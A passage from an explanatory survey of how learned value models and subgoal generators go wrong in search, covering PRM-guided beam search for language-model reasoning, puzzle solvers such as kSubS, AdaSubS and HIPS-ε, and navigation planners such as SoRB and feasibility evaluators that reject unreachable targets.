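In a second paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Search and Value Models* (2025), the same three researchers gave the scorer ten slightly different output layers, a form of ensemble that takes little extra compute. For each place in the beam, the program draws a random mixture of the ten and keeps the candidate that this mixture scores highest. A candidate with a low average score can therefore sometimes win a place if the layers disagree about it. The table gives coverage on GSM8K with Mistral.

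| Method | 1 solution | 8 solutions | 16 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 52.9% | 84.7% | 90.8% |
| Ordinary guided search | 75.4% | 84.0% | 85.8% |
| Uncertainty-aware search | 67.8% | 87.5% | 90.5% |

The new method removed most of the loss at 16 solutions, but it only matched repeated sampling. It did worse than ordinary search when the program kept a single path, because keeping an uncertain candidate then means dropping the best-scored one. The researchers also say the method was ineffective on MATH, where the scorer was too poor for uncertainty information to help.

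The early advantage of search in the table should also be weighed against the amount of text it generates. Guided search with one kept path writes eight candidates at every step, roughly as much text as eight complete solutions. At least one of those eight solutions is correct on 84.7% of the problems, compared with 75.4% for the search, although the correct solution still has to be identified.

This treatment of uncertainty is the opposite of the pessimism that suits a robot which must act on a single plan. A beam search can still succeed if it keeps a bad partial solution alongside a good one, because the bad one takes up only one place. It fails if it discards its last good one. Song and colleagues follow similar reasoning. Their program rescores uncertain candidates that might be good before it sets how much of the search each one gets. Rescoring is quick, since writing one new step takes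 about as long as 18 passes through the scorer.

Joo and Klabjan address errors that similar candidates share. Their method chooses the set of m candidates with the highest value of

(sum of scores) − B × √(sum of similarities)

The second sum runs over every ordered pair in the set, including each candidate paired with itself. Similarity is 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for very different ones, and B reflects how large the scorer's errors might be. Joo and Klabjan prove that, if similar candidates have similar errors, the subtracted term is the largest total error the chosen set could have. The method therefore picks the set with the highest guaranteed total.

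Suppose the program must keep two of three candidates. Two are almost identical and score 0.80 and 0.79, and the third is different and scores 0.70. With B at 0.3, the two similar candidates are worth 1.59 − 0.3 × √4 = 0.99. The first and third are worth 1.50 − 0.3 × √2 = 1.08, so the program keeps those. With B at 0.1, it would keep the two similar ones.

Joo and Klabjan tested the method on two small language models, using a PRM with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows final-answer accuracy with 64 parallel solutions per method.

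| Language model and benchmark | Best of 64 complete solutions | Ordinary PRM-guided beam search | Robust search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, GSM8K | 88.4% | 87.5% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, MATH | 76.8% | 76.6% | 78.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GSM8K | 89.6% | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH | 65.8% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The robust version solved 11 more of the 500 MATH problems than ordinary guided search with one model, and 19 more with the other. These gains are useful but much smaller than the average improvement of 17–35% that Joo and Klabjan report. That average is relative and depends heavily on two competition sets of 30 problems each, where a few extra solutions can nearly double a low score. In one case, solving a little over two more problems raised accuracy from 8.9% to 16.7%.

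They also added random noise to the PRM's scores on 100 MATH problems. When the noise had a standard deviation of 1, ordinary search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and robust search lost 1.4%. The noise was independent for each candidate, so this test does not directly check whether the method protects against shared errors, which is its main purpose. The extra computation took about 0.3% of the running time.

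*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes other ways to depend less on a single score. One takes a majority vote among the solutions that finish the beam search, and another combines a scorer of individual steps with one that looks further ahead.

### How far current systems use this kind of search

All of these experiments used small language models, with at most about 8 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger scorers or more training data would remove the problem.

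Leading systems mostly reason without a separate scorer to prune their text along the way. According to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), developers train modern reasoning models by reinforcement learning to write a long internal chain of thought before they answer. The model itself decides when to check a step or try another approach. *Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense* (2026) notes that step-level search is hard to apply to such models because they tend to outline the whole argument in an unstructured preamble. The paper nevertheless defends search, and reports that its method with an older, smaller model beat GPT-OSS-120B, an open reasoning model, on the tasks it tested.

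Beam search has not worked well on larger reasoning models either. In *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025), the accuracy of R1 and QwQ-32B dropped sharply at beam widths above 2, and GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-32B did not improve with wider beams.

Developers can spend more computation on a hard question by running several complete chains of thought in parallel, which *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) calls parallel thinking. In *HeavySkill* (2026), a language model reads the parallel solutions and writes a combined answer. *PRISM* (2026) uses a process reward model to score complete solutions. None of these approaches needs to discard a half-finished solution based on an early score, although a scorer or a summarizing model can still make the wrong choice at the end.

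The companies behind the strongest models publish few details of how their systems produce answers, so some may use step-level search without disclosing it. Judging by the published methods, step-level search is now used mainly to improve small models. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter model with PRM-guided search came close to a 32-billion-parameter model on three mathematics datasets.

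*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that use tree search to find good solutions and then train a language model on them. A scorer's mistakes could affect the trained model even if that model never searches. If the scorer keeps discarding a valid but unusual step, that step will be missing from the training examples, and the model will be less likely to propose it.

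## Puzzle solvers that search over proposed subgoals

A subgoal generator can propose states that the planner cannot reach, as well as harmful ones. A robot arm or a Go program may evaluate its options incorrectly, but it can carry out any of them.

Puzzles are a good place to study these errors because a program can check every move against exact rules. In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small warehouse. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks* (Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues, 2021) introduced kSubS, a method that solves such puzzles by searching over states k moves apart. In the paper's Sokoban tests, k was 4.

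### How subgoal search works

The main version of kSubS uses *best-first search*, which keeps a list of states it has found but not yet explored and always explores the one with the highest value. On a Sokoban board, it works like this:

1. The program takes the state that seems closest to a solution from the list.
2. The subgoal generator proposes up to four states that might occur four moves later on the way to a solution.
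3. The low-level policy tries to get to each proposed state within four moves. If it fails, the program discards the proposal.
4. The value function estimates how far each remaining state is from the solution, and the program adds the state to the list.
5. The program repeats these steps until it reaches a solved board or has used up its budget of 5,000 states.

The generator and the value function learn from recordings of solved puzzles. For each recorded state, the generator learns to predict the state four moves later, and the value function learns to predict how many moves were left. The low-level policy in Sokoban needs no learning. It tries every sequence of up to four moves, which takes less than 1% of the running time because there are only four directions.

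Czechowski and colleagues also tested kSubS on Rubik's Cube and on INT, a benchmark in which a program proves inequalities by applying axioms. A proof step in INT can have up to a million options, so trying every sequence is infeasible. In both domains, the low-level policy is a neural network that takes the current state and the subgoal as input and outputs the next action.

### Impossible subgoals and harmful ones

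Suppose a Sokoban board is 20 moves from its solution, and the generator proposes three states.

| Proposed state | Can the player get there in four moves? | Estimated moves left | True moves left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A box is three squares nearer its target | Yes | 16 | 16 |
| A box has vanished | No | 8 | – |
| A box is in the corner next to its target | Yes | 12 | No solution |

A generator that edits the board square by square can erase a box from one square and fail to draw it on another. No legal move removes a box, so the low-level policy fails to reach the resulting board and the program discards the proposal, even if it scores well because a board with one box fewer to move looks nearly solved.

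The corner state passes the reachability check because the player can easily push the box there. The check only establishes that the player can get from one state to another. Deciding whether the puzzle can still be solved afterwards is much harder. For arbitrary Sokoban boards this problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every board. A simple rule could catch a box in a corner, but boxes can also block each other in less obvious ways.

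Only the value function is left to tell the two states apart, and here it ranks them wrongly. It was trained only on successful solutions, in which a box close to its target was a sign that the puzzle was nearly finished. It therefore estimates 12 moves left from the dead end and 16 from the sound state, so the program explores the dead end first.

### What unreachable proposals cost

If a fraction p of the generator's proposals is reachable, a program that checks each proposal needs 1/p proposals on average to find a reachable one, which is only slightly more than one when p is high. Without checks, longer plans are more likely to include an unreachable subgoal. If reachability is independent from one subgoal to the next, the probability that all ten subgoals in a plan are reachable is 0.60 when p is 0.95 and 0.11 when p is 0.8.

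Checking subgoals also takes time. When the low-level policy is a neural network, checking a subgoal k moves away can take up to k calls to the network. Unreachable subgoals tend to take the longest, because the policy runs until it reaches its step limit.

In *Fast and Precise*, Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues (2022) found that nearly 90% of proposed Sokoban subgoals four moves ahead were reachable, compared with only 50% of those sixteen moves ahead. Finding a usable subgoal therefore takes an average of about 1.1 proposals and up to 4.4 policy calls at four moves, and 2 proposals and up to 32 calls at sixteen. But a 48-move solution needs twelve four-move subgoals and only three sixteen-move ones.

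Whether sixteen-move or four-move subgoals work better depends on how many states the search can visit. With 100 states, a search using sixteen-move subgoals solved 13.7% of boards and one using four-move subgoals solved 8.2%. With 5,000 states, the four-move search did better, solving 68.1% compared with 60.5%. A search using eight-move subgoals beat both at each limit, solving 26.0% with 100 states and 85.6% with 5,000.

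Zawalski and colleagues' own method, AdaSubS, proposes subgoals at several distances. In Sokoban, it has generators for subgoals eight, four and two moves ahead. It turns to a shorter-distance generator only when the longer ones have no states left to explore. It used the eight-move generator 92% of the time.

AdaSubS also replaces most of the reachability checks with a single call to a classifier, a network that estimates the probability that the low-level policy will reach a subgoal. In Sokoban, the program accepts the subgoal if this probability is above 0.99 and rejects it if it is below 0.1. Only in between does it run the policy. The classifier settled about 70% of cases by itself. Its training examples are proposals that the policy has already tried to reach, so it learns what this particular policy can do. (Predicting reachability for states unlike any an agent has experienced is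 a harder problem.)

The classifier makes two kinds of error, with different consequences. At the chosen threshold, about 3% of the subgoals it accepts are unreachable. The program detects these errors only after it has a complete chain of subgoals and runs the policy along it to fill in the moves. If the policy cannot reach one of the subgoals, the whole search fails. With seven accepted subgoals and independent errors, that would happen about 19% of the time.

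The actual loss was far smaller. With a budget of 5,000 states, AdaSubS solved 93.4% of Sokoban boards with the classifier and 93.6% without it. The policy itself had checked some of the links. The final check is also more lenient, since it allows 18 moves per link, while the ordinary check for an eight-move subgoal allows 10.

In the opposite error, about 1% of reachable subgoals are rejected. This usually just makes the search longer, because AdaSubS can still accept the same state if the generator proposes it again from a different state. kSubS marks every proposal as seen before checking it, so if the policy fails to reach a state once, the program never tries that state again.

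The table shows the percentage of 1,000 puzzles solved. The kSubS column gives results for subgoals of eight moves in Sokoban, four moves on the cube and three steps in INT.

| Puzzle and budget | kSubS | AdaSubS without classifier | AdaSubS with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 100 states | 4.7 | 63.4 | 72.2 |
| Sokoban, 5,000 states | 84.4 | 93.6 | 93.4 |
| Rubik's Cube, 400 states | 24.5 | 52.4 | 58.0 |
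| Rubik's Cube, 6,000 states | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| INT, 50 states | 0.2 | 51.5 | 59.0 |
| INT, 1,000 states | 90.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |

Mixing distances mattered much more than the classifier, which added 6 to 9 points when the budget was small and nothing when it was large. On the cube, the classifier even reduced the number of puzzles solved by eight in a thousand, possibly because of false acceptances.

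AdaSubS also saved little or no computing time over kSubS, and its gain was mainly in the number of boards solved. An average Sokoban search took 4,576 policy calls with kSubS and 248 with AdaSubS. But AdaSubS called its generators more often, and the average time per board rose from 48.7 to 54.4 seconds. When the generators used a setting that needed less computation, the average time fell slightly, from 33.6 seconds with kSubS to 30.6 with AdaSubS.

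AdaSubS's search order also seems to limit the harm from overrated states. Zawalski and colleagues tested a variant that always picks the highest-valued state and tries subgoals at every distance from it before moving on. With a budget of 100 states, the variant solved 54.6% of Sokoban boards, compared with 72.2% for AdaSubS. They suspect that when the value function overrates a region, the variant uses its budget to run all three generators there, whereas AdaSubS first tries its longest steps from states elsewhere.

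### Solutions the generator never proposes

A search is *complete* if it finds a solution whenever one exists, given enough time. Neither kSubS nor AdaSubS is complete. Suppose the only way to solve a board is to push a box a few squares away from its target to clear a passage. If the generator never proposes this detour, the state after it never enters the tree, and searching longer won't find the solution. The beam searches over reasoning steps did generate good candidates, but lost them by scoring them too low.

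In *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees*, Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023) compared how many puzzles different methods solve with no limit on the search. Their earlier subgoal method, HIPS, has one generator that proposes subgoals at varying distances. In the sliding tile puzzle, the player slides 24 numbered tiles into order.

| Method | Sokoban | Sliding tile puzzle |
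|---|---|---|
| kSubS | 90.5% | 93.3% |
| AdaSubS | 91.3% | 0.0% |
| HIPS | 97.9% | 95.0% |
| HIPS-ε | 100% | 100% |
| Search over single moves | 100% | 100% |

HIPS-ε restores completeness by adding every legal single move to the candidates at each state. Any solution is a sequence of single moves, so the program can always find one, even if the generator proposes no useful subgoals.

The number ε sets how much of the search goes to single moves. HIPS-ε gives every path a probability, which it finds by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, and it prefers short paths with high probabilities. A subgoal's probability is (1 − ε) times what the generator's network gives it, and a single move's is ε times what a separate move network gives it. Without a distance estimate, the number of states the search expands before it finds a particular solution is at most

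depth of the solution / probability of its path

Each single move in the solution therefore multiplies this limit by 1/ε. With ε at 0.001, a solution with two single moves has a limit at least a million times higher than the network probabilities for those steps alone would give. The search is guaranteed to end, but it may take a very long time.

Small values of ε usually worked best, since most progress came from subgoals. After 200 expansions, HIPS-ε had solved 93.1% of the Sokoban boards, while the search over single moves had solved 16.2%.

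Zawalski and colleagues had suggested a simpler repair for AdaSubS: trying single moves only when the search has run out of subgoals. Kujanpää and colleagues treat this as the limit in which ε shrinks to zero. It worked best in Sokoban, but ε = 0.00001 worked better for the sliding tiles. It also fails if the number of possible states is infinite and the generator keeps proposing new, reachable but useless subgoals, because the search never runs out of them and so never tries the single move it needs.

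Completeness matters most when puzzles differ from those the generator was trained on. In Box-World, an agent opens locked boxes with coloured keys. Each key works only once, so using it on the wrong box can lead to a dead end. Kujanpää and colleagues trained HIPS on puzzles with three false trails, then tested it on puzzles with four longer ones. The share it solved fell from over 99% to about 66%. HIPS-ε still solved all the harder puzzles, and larger values of ε worked better than they had on the familiar ones.

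The extra moves can even speed up a search that would have succeeded without them. On sliding tile puzzles that HIPS could already solve, they cut the average number of expansions from 108.9 to 95.6. But the method still relies on its estimate of the distance to the goal. It solved 93.7% of the sliding tile puzzles within 200 expansions with that estimate, and 0.5% without it. The estimate mattered less in Sokoban, where the method solved 92.9% of puzzles with it and 88.8% without it.

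The guarantee also requires exact rules. With a learned transition model, the program can accept a plan that contains an impossible move, like the Borderworld agent's plan to walk through the border.

### Using subgoals only as directions

In *Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals*, Tuero, Buro and Lelis (2025) keep the search complete by building the tree from single moves instead of subgoals. The subgoals only influence which moves the program tries first.

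At each state, a generator proposes four subgoals. One network gives the probability of each move if the player were heading for a particular subgoal, and another gives each subgoal a weight. The program then averages the move probabilities using these weights. For example, with two subgoals weighted 0.7 and 0.3, a move with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.2 for the second gets an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

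An impossible subgoal does much less damage here. A proposed board with a box missing may still lead the program to favour moves towards that box. The program never has to reach the proposed board, so it doesn't need to check whether the board is reachable.

Tuero and colleagues compared this method with HIPS-ε on 100 test puzzles of each kind. With a limit of 8,000 expansions, HIPS-ε solved every puzzle in Sokoban and Box-World, but only 19 in CraftWorld, where an agent gathers materials and makes tools, and none in BoulderDash, where it collects diamonds from locked rooms. Their method solved all 100 puzzles of each kind. They say HIPS-ε failed because these more complicated scenes are hard to generate, and a generator can easily leave out the agent or a key. HIPS-ε is complete, so it would have solved the remaining puzzles with enough expansions.

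Their method also needs no recordings of solved puzzles, which may not exist for hard ones. It starts with untrained networks and tries 10,000 training puzzles again and again. Earlier methods of this kind threw away every search that ended without a solution. Tuero and colleagues use those failed searches to learn subgoals:

1. The program treats the states it visited as a network of places connected by moves.
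2. A standard clustering method groups closely connected states.
3. The program picks one state from each of two neighbouring groups, along with a sequence of moves that leads from one to the other.
4. The generator learns to propose the destination, and the move network learns how to get there.

Every subgoal in these examples is reachable, because the search found a route to it. The examples can't show whether reaching a subgoal helps solve the puzzle. The network that weights the subgoals and the estimate of the distance to the goal are therefore trained only on successful searches.

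On harder versions of three puzzles, the method had solved nearly every training puzzle before a 16-hour limit.

| Training puzzles solved, out of 10,000 | Without subgoals | With subgoals, no distance estimate | With subgoals and distance estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CraftWorld | 54 | 9 | 9,985 |
| BoulderDash | 19 | 31 | 10,000 |
| Travelling salesman | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

On two of the three puzzles, subgoals helped little without a distance estimate. In an experiment on ordinary BoulderDash puzzles, learning subgoals from successful searches alone made training much more efficient, and adding failed searches improved efficiency further.

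The number of subgoals also mattered. In CraftWorld, the trained program needed 103 expansions per puzzle with four subgoals, 264 with one and 305 with sixteen. Tuero and colleagues suggest that unused subgoals push the average towards treating all moves alike.

In Sokoban, the version without subgoals initially solved more training puzzles for the same effort, but the two versions ended up about equal. The researchers think the clustering found no useful structure in this game. The clustering groups states by how closely moves connect them, and the positions just before and after a fatal push are only one move apart.

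### When subgoals make a search more reliable

In *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024), Zawalski, Góral and colleagues, several of whom helped develop kSubS and AdaSubS, rebuilt both methods from scratch and compared them with searches over single moves. All the methods used the same value function, so the team could test how errors in it affected each one.

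Random noise was added to the value estimates on Rubik's Cube, Sokoban and the sliding tile puzzle. When the noise was large enough to make the estimates meaningless, the single-move searches solved almost nothing. kSubS still solved 40% to 90% of the puzzles, depending on the type, and AdaSubS was almost unaffected.

Czechowski and colleagues had predicted this kind of protection. Suppose the noise in each estimate of the remaining distance has a standard deviation of 3 moves. The program then ranks two states in the wrong order 41% of the time if their true remaining distances differ by one move, but only 3% of the time if they differ by eight.

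Zawalski and colleagues derive a formula for how much progress a search makes when it repeatedly picks the best-scored of b candidates. They assume that each candidate changes the distance to the goal by a random amount between −k and k moves, and that each score has a random error between −σ and σ. When σ is much larger than k, the expected progress per choice is approximately

b × k² / (6σ)

With three candidates and errors of up to 20 moves, a search over single moves advances 0.025 moves per choice. By the exact formula, a search over eight-move subgoals advances 1.4 moves per choice, or 0.175 per move made, which is seven times as much. The formula assumes that every subgoal is reachable, so it doesn't account for the effect of bad proposals.

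The formula also leaves out the information in the subgoals themselves. With random values, AdaSubS follows one proposed subgoal after another until it gets stuck, then starts again from a random state in its tree. Its strong performance under these conditions shows that much of the guidance comes from the generator. The search therefore depends less on the value function and more on the generator, but the test added no errors to the generator. When Zawalski and colleagues tried Sokoban boards with unfamiliar layouts, the performance of kSubS collapsed at the longer of its two subgoal distances. They attribute this to invalid and unreachable proposals, which cannot occur in a search over legal moves.

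Random noise is also a mild kind of error. A value function that overrates every box near a target will make the same mistake at any distance. Dead ends test for this kind of systematic error, and the subgoal methods did better on them too. The table shows the share of dead ends among the states each method encountered in Sokoban.

| Method | Dead ends |
|---|---|
| Monte Carlo tree search, single moves | 22.0% |
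| Best-first search, single moves | 18.5% |
| A* search, single moves | 13.7% |
| kSubS, four-move subgoals | 12.7% |
| kSubS, eight-move subgoals | 10.0% |
| AdaSubS | 8.9% |

A* is a best-first search that also counts the moves already made, which discourages it from going ever deeper in one place.

With subgoals, the search also visited fewer states before leaving a dead end. On 128 boards, kSubS entered dead ends in 3 searches and visited 118 states beyond them, or about 39 per affected search. Best-first search entered dead ends in 18 searches and visited 4,431 states beyond them, or about 246 per affected search.

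In one kSubS search, a box was stuck, and the generator kept proposing boards on which the box was free. The policy could not reach any of these boards, so that branch ended after 18 states. A search over single moves always has another legal move to try, and it stays in the dead end until the values there fall below those elsewhere. The reachability check had let the harmful subgoal into the tree, but it then stopped the search from going further in that direction.

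### Where the advantage disappears

The benefits of subgoals depended heavily on the training data. For Rubik's Cube, Zawalski and colleagues combined solutions from four sources, including a fast computer solver that needs 20 to 40 moves and a beginner's method that needs 150 to 200. The value function trained on this mixture gave estimates ranging from 14 to 90 moves for fully scrambled cubes, although 26 are always enough.

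The beginner's method solves the cube layer by layer. The estimated distance to the solved state rises for the first 30 moves or so, because the emerging layers look like the start of a long solution. A single-move search usually turns back when the estimate rises, but five subgoals of six moves each are enough to get past these moves.

Both the gap and the advantage disappeared when the data came from only one source. When all the solutions came from the beginner's method, best-first search over single moves did about as well as AdaSubS. When they all came from reversed random scrambles, the subgoal methods led with a small budget, but best-first search led with a larger one.

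The 2022 paper on AdaSubS had reported a very different result for reversed scrambles, with best-first search solving 1.8% of cubes within 6,000 states and AdaSubS solving 99.2%. Zawalski and colleagues suspect that the earlier value function had not been trained for long enough, which would hurt a single-move search much more than a subgoal search. The earlier best-first search also considered exactly three moves at each state. The new one adds moves until their combined probability passes a threshold, which worked much better once they had tuned it.

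Subgoal methods kept their advantage where there were very many possible actions. When the researchers gave the cube solvers 100 copies of every move, success rates fell below 35% for all the single-move searches, because the moves that looked best were often copies of each other. The subgoal methods hardly changed, because their generators propose states rather than moves. They also did clearly better than the single-move searches on INT.

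The way researchers count the search budget can also favor subgoal methods. Suppose an agent has to cross an empty room 100 squares wide. If only subgoals count as steps, a method that proposes the far side as its only subgoal takes one step, while an ordinary search takes 100, although both visit the same squares. Zawalski and colleagues therefore count every state a method visits, including those between subgoals.

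By this measure, HIPS and HIPS-ε did badly. On the sliding tile puzzle, they visited over 100 times as many states as the other methods, and Zawalski and colleagues excluded both from their main comparison for being too slow. Kujanpää and colleagues counted expansions in their main results, but they also measured running time and moves made in the puzzle, and report that HIPS-ε generally did better than the other methods on those too. The disagreement remains unresolved. Counting all visited states also removed most of kSubS's apparent lead over best-first search in Sokoban, where the two visited similar numbers of states to solve a board.

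## Agents that head for states they cannot reach

A puzzle solver can test a proposed subgoal before committing to it, because it can work out from the rules exactly where every move leads. A robot in an unfamiliar building has no such rules, so it relies on a learned estimate of how far away each subgoal is. If that estimate is wrong, the robot may spend a whole attempt heading for a place it cannot reach.

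### False shortcuts between remembered states

An agent can avoid imaginary goals by choosing subgoals only from states it has visited. In *Search on the Replay Buffer*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019) tried this method, which they call SoRB, with an agent that navigates simulated houses using camera images.

The agent first learns a policy for travelling from one state to another. During this training, every step costs it 1 point until it arrives, so the value of a state is minus the number of steps still to go. The same training therefore produces both a policy and an estimate of distance. On its own, the policy reaches nearby goals but usually fails at distant ones, so SoRB breaks up long journeys:

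1. It takes 1,000 remembered observations as the points of a graph.
2. It estimates the distance from each point to every other, and links two points if the estimate is below a cut-off of 3 steps.
3. It finds the shortest path through these links from the agent's position to the goal.
4. The policy heads for the first point on that path.

Suppose the agent is at S and the goal, G, is on the far side of a wall. The route around the wall passes through A, B and C, and each of its four legs takes 2 steps, for a total of 8. Of the ten distances between these five points in the direction of travel, the network estimates nine correctly. The error is between A and G, which are on opposite sides of the wall. The network estimates that they are 1 step apart instead of 6. The shortest path according to these estimates is S–A–G, with a length of 3, so the agent walks to A and gets stuck against the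 wall.

If the network had instead overestimated the distance between A and B as 9 steps, the error would have been harmless, because a search without a cut-off could have gone directly from S to B, which the network correctly estimates at 4 steps. A shortest-path search tends to include links that are falsely short and avoid those that are falsely long, which is another case of the optimizer's curse. 1,000 observations form almost a million pairs, counting each direction separately. Even if the network badly underestimates the distance for only one pair in 10,000, the graph has about 100 false shortcuts, which Eysenbach and colleagues call wormholes.

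The cut-off removes some of these underestimates. If the network had estimated that A and G were 4 steps apart, the path through that link would still have looked shorter than the real route (6 steps against 8), but the search would have ignored the link because 4 is above the cut-off. An estimate of 1 is below the cut-off, so the search keeps the link. The cut-off has to suit the graph, since a very low one also removes real links and a high one lets in more underestimates. Eysenbach and colleagues found that both hurt performance.

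SoRB's other protection is an ensemble of three value networks. Suppose their estimates of the distance from A to G are 1, 6 and 7 steps. The maximum is 7 and the average is about 4.7, so the program drops the link whichever it uses. In the experiments, the average worked as well as the more pessimistic maximum, which surprised the researchers. The ensemble increased success by 10–20% for goals at least 10 steps away. When the three networks shared their early layers to save training time, they made similar mistakes and the wormholes came back.

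Some pairs of states have no route between them, and an ordinary network can't output an infinite distance. SoRB's networks instead assign a probability to each number of steps up to a limit, with a final category for everything beyond it. Without this change, the agent did worse than one that moved at random.

The full method reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away, while the success rates of four earlier methods fell quickly with distance. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested it in 22 new houses, after collecting 1,000 random observations in each. It reached almost 80% of goals 10 steps away and 40% of goals 20 steps away. Without the search, the agent reached less than 20% of the nearer goals and almost none of the farther ones.

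Accurate distances seem to explain much of this success. SPTM, an older graph-based method, had a better policy than SoRB when neither used search, but its distances reflected how a random walker would travel. When Eysenbach and colleagues replaced SoRB's policy with SPTM's and kept SoRB's distances, the success rate did not change.

SoRB's subgoals are all real states, but the agent may no longer be able to reach some of them. This is a serious problem where some actions are irreversible, but it hardly matters in a house, where the agent can walk back the way it came. SoRB also needs stored observations of a place before it can plan there, while a generator can propose subgoals in a place the agent has never seen.

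### Keeping subgoals close

An unrestricted subgoal generator will often propose states too far away. *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) studies agents with two learned policies. A high-level policy proposes a subgoal every k steps, and a low-level policy gets a reward for approaching it. The paper's *adjacency constraint* limits the proposals to states the agent could reach within k steps.

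This restriction need not make the plan worse. Suppose k is 10 and the best subgoal is 30 steps away. The shortest path to it passes through a state 10 steps away, and heading for that state produces the same first ten moves. Zhang and colleagues prove that the restriction therefore preserves the best possible plan if the low-level policy is perfect, every action has one definite result, and every state is reachable from every other. *Adjacency Constraint for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the analysis to actions with random results, where the restriction can worsen the plan, but only up to a limit that depends on the environment.

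In practice, the program records which visited states the agent has travelled between within k steps, and trains a network to generalize from these records. The high-level policy then pays a penalty proportional to

max(d/k − 1, 0)

where d is the estimated number of steps to the subgoal. With k at 10, a subgoal 8 steps away costs nothing and one 15 steps away costs half a unit. On five navigation and collection tasks, the method did about as well as the leading earlier method on one and better on the other four. It also performed about as well as a version that used the true adjacency of states, so errors in the learned network did little damage there.

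In those tasks, a subgoal was just a position on a map, which could be too far away but not internally inconsistent. A generator that proposes a complete picture of a future state can make more kinds of mistake. The proof also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which rules out irreversible actions.

### Nonexistent and no-longer-reachable states

*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) starts from the view that learned generators will inevitably propose some impossible states, and that a planner should learn to reject them. An earlier version, *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision-Making* (2024), introduced a small grid world for studying the problem.

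In the SwordShieldMonster world, an agent moves one cell at a time among patches of lava that end the episode. It must pick up a sword and a shield, in either order, and then reach a monster to earn the only reward. Reaching the monster without both items also ends the episode. There is always a safe route, and the agent can't put down an item it has picked up.

The generator proposes pictures of the whole grid, and Zhao and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such a picture can be unreachable:

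- A *nonexistent* state never occurs. The picture may have no agent in it, or it may show the agent in a cell that lava surrounds on all sides.
- A *no-longer-reachable* state does occur, but the agent can't get there from its present state. Once the agent has the sword, every state in which it has no sword is out of reach for the rest of the episode.

Sokoban has both kinds of unreachable state. A board with a missing box can't occur in the game, while a board where a stuck box is free again is a valid position that the player can no longer reach.

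A planner can recognize that a valid state is no longer reachable only by comparing it with the agent's current state, whereas a nonexistent state may look wrong on its own. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an agent that already has both items plans to reach the monster through a state in which it has neither. In another, the plan goes through a cell enclosed by lava. Both plans contain a false shortcut like the one through the wall, and following the one through the lava could end the episode.

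### Why achieved goals teach little about impossible ones

Agents that learn to reach goals are often trained with *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose an agent sets out for the shield and ends up in the top left corner. The recording still shows how to reach that corner, so the training program replaces the original goal with the corner and treats the attempt as a success. The agent can then learn from almost every failure.

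It also removes most of the evidence about what the agent can't do. If every replacement goal is a state that the agent reached later in the same episode, every example is a success. A network that rates all states as reachable fits these data, and nothing in them corrects its estimate for a picture with no agent. In the doctoral thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) points out that scaling up training alone does not solve this.

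What the network can learn depends on where its training targets come from.

| Source of the training target | What it teaches | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Later states in the same episode | How far away reachable states are | Anything unreachable |
| Any state in the same episode | Also that some earlier states are now out of reach | States from other episodes, and nonexistent states |
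| States from other episodes in the same layout | Which real states are out of reach, and how far away distant ones are | Nonexistent states |
| States from the generator | Which of its own proposals are unreachable | Real states that it seldom proposes in training |

For example, an agent picks up the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another. Neither episode contains both the "sword only" and "shield only" states. Pairing a state from one episode with a target from the other gives the network an example of two real states that are unreachable from each other.

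Short episodes cause a related problem. If the agent walks into lava after six steps, relabelling within that episode produces no target more than six steps away. The network then has to extrapolate the distance to anything further off, including states the agent can reach.

### Learning to recognize unreachable states

Some planners, such as Director, a 2022 system that sets its own subgoals, accept whatever their generator proposes. Zhao and colleagues add a separate network, the *feasibility evaluator*, which estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed target. It learns alongside the planner from recorded moves:

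1. The program takes a recorded move from one state to the next, and chooses a target.
2. If the move arrives at the target, the distance from the starting state is 1.
3. If the move ends the episode somewhere else, the distance is infinite.
4. In all other cases, the new estimate for the starting state is 1 plus the current estimate for the next state.

Suppose the evaluator initially estimates that a picture with no agent in it is 3 steps from every state. No recorded move ever arrives at that picture, so no data keeps the estimate low, and each full round of updates raises it by a step, to 4, 5, 6 and so on. For a reachable target, the recorded moves that arrive there keep the estimate for neighbouring states at 1, and the estimates for other states settle accordingly. The estimates therefore separate reachable targets from unreachable ones without anyone labelling states as possible or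 impossible.

The evaluator gives a probability to each number of steps, using 16 categories in the experiments, the last of which also covers everything longer. In the example, all the probability has moved into that last category after 13 rounds. The program finds the chance of arriving within a given number of steps by adding the probabilities up to that number. If the evaluator gives 10% to 2 steps, 40% to 3 steps, 20% to 4 steps and the rest to the last category, the chance of arriving within 3 steps is 50%, and within 15 steps it is 70%. Planners that look one step ahead or far ahead can therefore use the same evaluator. The estimates are based on the agent's current policy, so they measure what this agent can reach, not what a perfect one could.

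SoRB's networks learned distances in much the same way as the evaluator. The main difference is the training targets. In the evaluator's standard mixture, half the targets come from the same episode, a quarter from other episodes in the same layout, and a quarter from the generator. The generator produces new targets during training, so the evaluator's training data reflects changes in the generator.

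### Tests with three planners

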